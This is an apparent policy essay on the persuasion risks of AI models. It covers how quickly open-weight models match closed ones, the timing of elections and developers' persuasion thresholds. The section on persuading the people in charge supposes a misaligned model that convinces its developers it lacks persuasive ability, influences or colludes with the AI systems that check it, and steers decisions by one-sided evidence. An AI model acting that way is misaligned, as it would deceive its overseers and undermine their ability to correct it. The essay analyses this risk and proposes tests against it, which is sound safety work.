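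*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

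Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, a measure that is probably more relevant to running a campaign. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If so, Raschka's figure may be too short.

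In Raschka's comparison, Kimi caught up with Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score in Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns. If Kimi were equally good at such campaigns, anyone with the necessary hardware could have run a comparable model without effective safeguards about nine weeks after Anthropic published that result. That assumption is very uncertain, since a general index doesn't measure how well a model manages fake accounts. For conversation alone, the gap may be shorter than three months, since Hackenburg and colleagues made even a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

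A three-month delay can still be useful. If a company had released a model on 2 August 2026 and kept effective safeguards on it, a lag of 93 days would have meant that an open-weight equivalent appeared on 3 November, the day of the US midterms, too late to be of much use in the campaign. Platforms and election officials could use such a delay to prepare, provided the developer told them what it had found. Raschka measures the lag from public releases, so a developer that tests a model during training can give them even more time.

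The lag also affects how long a closed developer would keep its own safeguards. Google considers other public models when it decides on a release, so a manipulation threshold might require special safeguards for only a few months, until an open-weight model catches up. OpenAI has a comparable clause for the risks it tracks, but it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

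Thresholds would hold back the capability for longer if open-weight developers used them too. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, including those with open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one, so US developers still decide for themselves whether to release weights.

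### Persuading the people in charge

Mowshowitz worries about the model itself as well as the people who misuse it. If a model could persuade almost anyone of anything, it could presumably persuade its developers that it has no such ability, and perhaps also the other AI systems that help to check it.

For this to lead to harm, the model would need aims that conflict with its developer's. It would also have to talk to the people who make decisions about it, change their minds, and not be contradicted by other evidence they trust. Engineers talk to their models every day, so the sceptics' best argument about influence operations, that few people will talk to a stranger's chatbot, doesn't apply here. The model would also need to convince only a handful of people, rather than the thousands a propagandist needs.

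Overseers have some protection that voters lack. They know the model might be misaligned, they can look at its logs, and several of them can review the same decision. Existing experiments provide little evidence on whether this is enough. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14-minute conversations about British policy with people who had no special knowledge of the subject, which is very different from months of work with a trusted assistant.

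OpenAI covers part of the problem without a persuasion category. One of its research categories, "Undermining Safeguards", includes deception and collusion with the AI systems that oversee a model. But a model could also influence a decision without lying, by repeatedly presenting the evidence for one option and leaving out the rest.

Researchers could test this by giving reviewers software or a safety report with a known flaw. Some would read a neutral summary, and others would discuss the work with a model instructed to win their approval. Comparing how often each group approves the flawed work would measure this risk better than a change of opinion on taxes. A high result should lead to safeguards such as independent reviewers who never talk to the model. The safeguards in the table wouldn't help much, because they target users rather than the model.

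### Between a full threshold and none

Developers could base a persuasion threshold on cost rather than persuasiveness, for instance by setting it at the point where a team with the model can run a specified campaign for half the price of the best alternative. Nobody would then have to decide whether a given argument is manipulative. OpenAI's "net new" criterion already allows for this kind of threshold, and the company's high threshold for cyberattacks similarly concerns models that remove bottlenecks to scaling them up.

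However, the result would depend on what the model is compared with. In the dam example, the model would cross the threshold when compared with a team without AI, but not when compared with a team using a free open-weight model. Lower costs also don't guarantee that a campaign reaches anyone, and they help a charity's honest campaign as well as a propagandist's.

An autonomy threshold would depend on how much of a campaign a model can run without help. Anthropic's campaign test could already support one if the company judged autonomy separately from the effect on people. Neither a cost threshold nor an autonomy threshold would cover a model that persuades its overseers, so that risk needs its own test.

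Shared incident reporting would be useful with or without a threshold. Since many operators use several companies' models, the companies could report to a common body which accounts were involved, what work the model did and how many people were behind the operation. That body would pass the relevant parts to social media platforms. In its current framework, OpenAI promises outside reports when the law requires them or when another kind of report seems advisable, but few influence operations are likely to meet the legal tests. Like monitoring, reporting comes late and misses operations that use privately run models, and a genuine activist could lose their account because of a false report.

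The most practical compromise is a threshold that triggers closer monitoring rather than an automatic delay. Google's Tracked Capability Levels, which call for measures proportionate to a lesser risk, could serve as a template. A company whose model crossed such a level would publish the size of the persuasive effect, check the identity of customers who generate political text in bulk, look for coordinated accounts, and warn platforms before the release. Laboratory results are strong enough to justify preparation, but nobody has connected a particular score to serious harm, so it would be hard to justify withholding a useful model because of its score alone.

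The trigger would have to work differently for an open-weight model, because its developer can't monitor private copies. The developer could first offer the model only as an online service for a few months, investigate how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.
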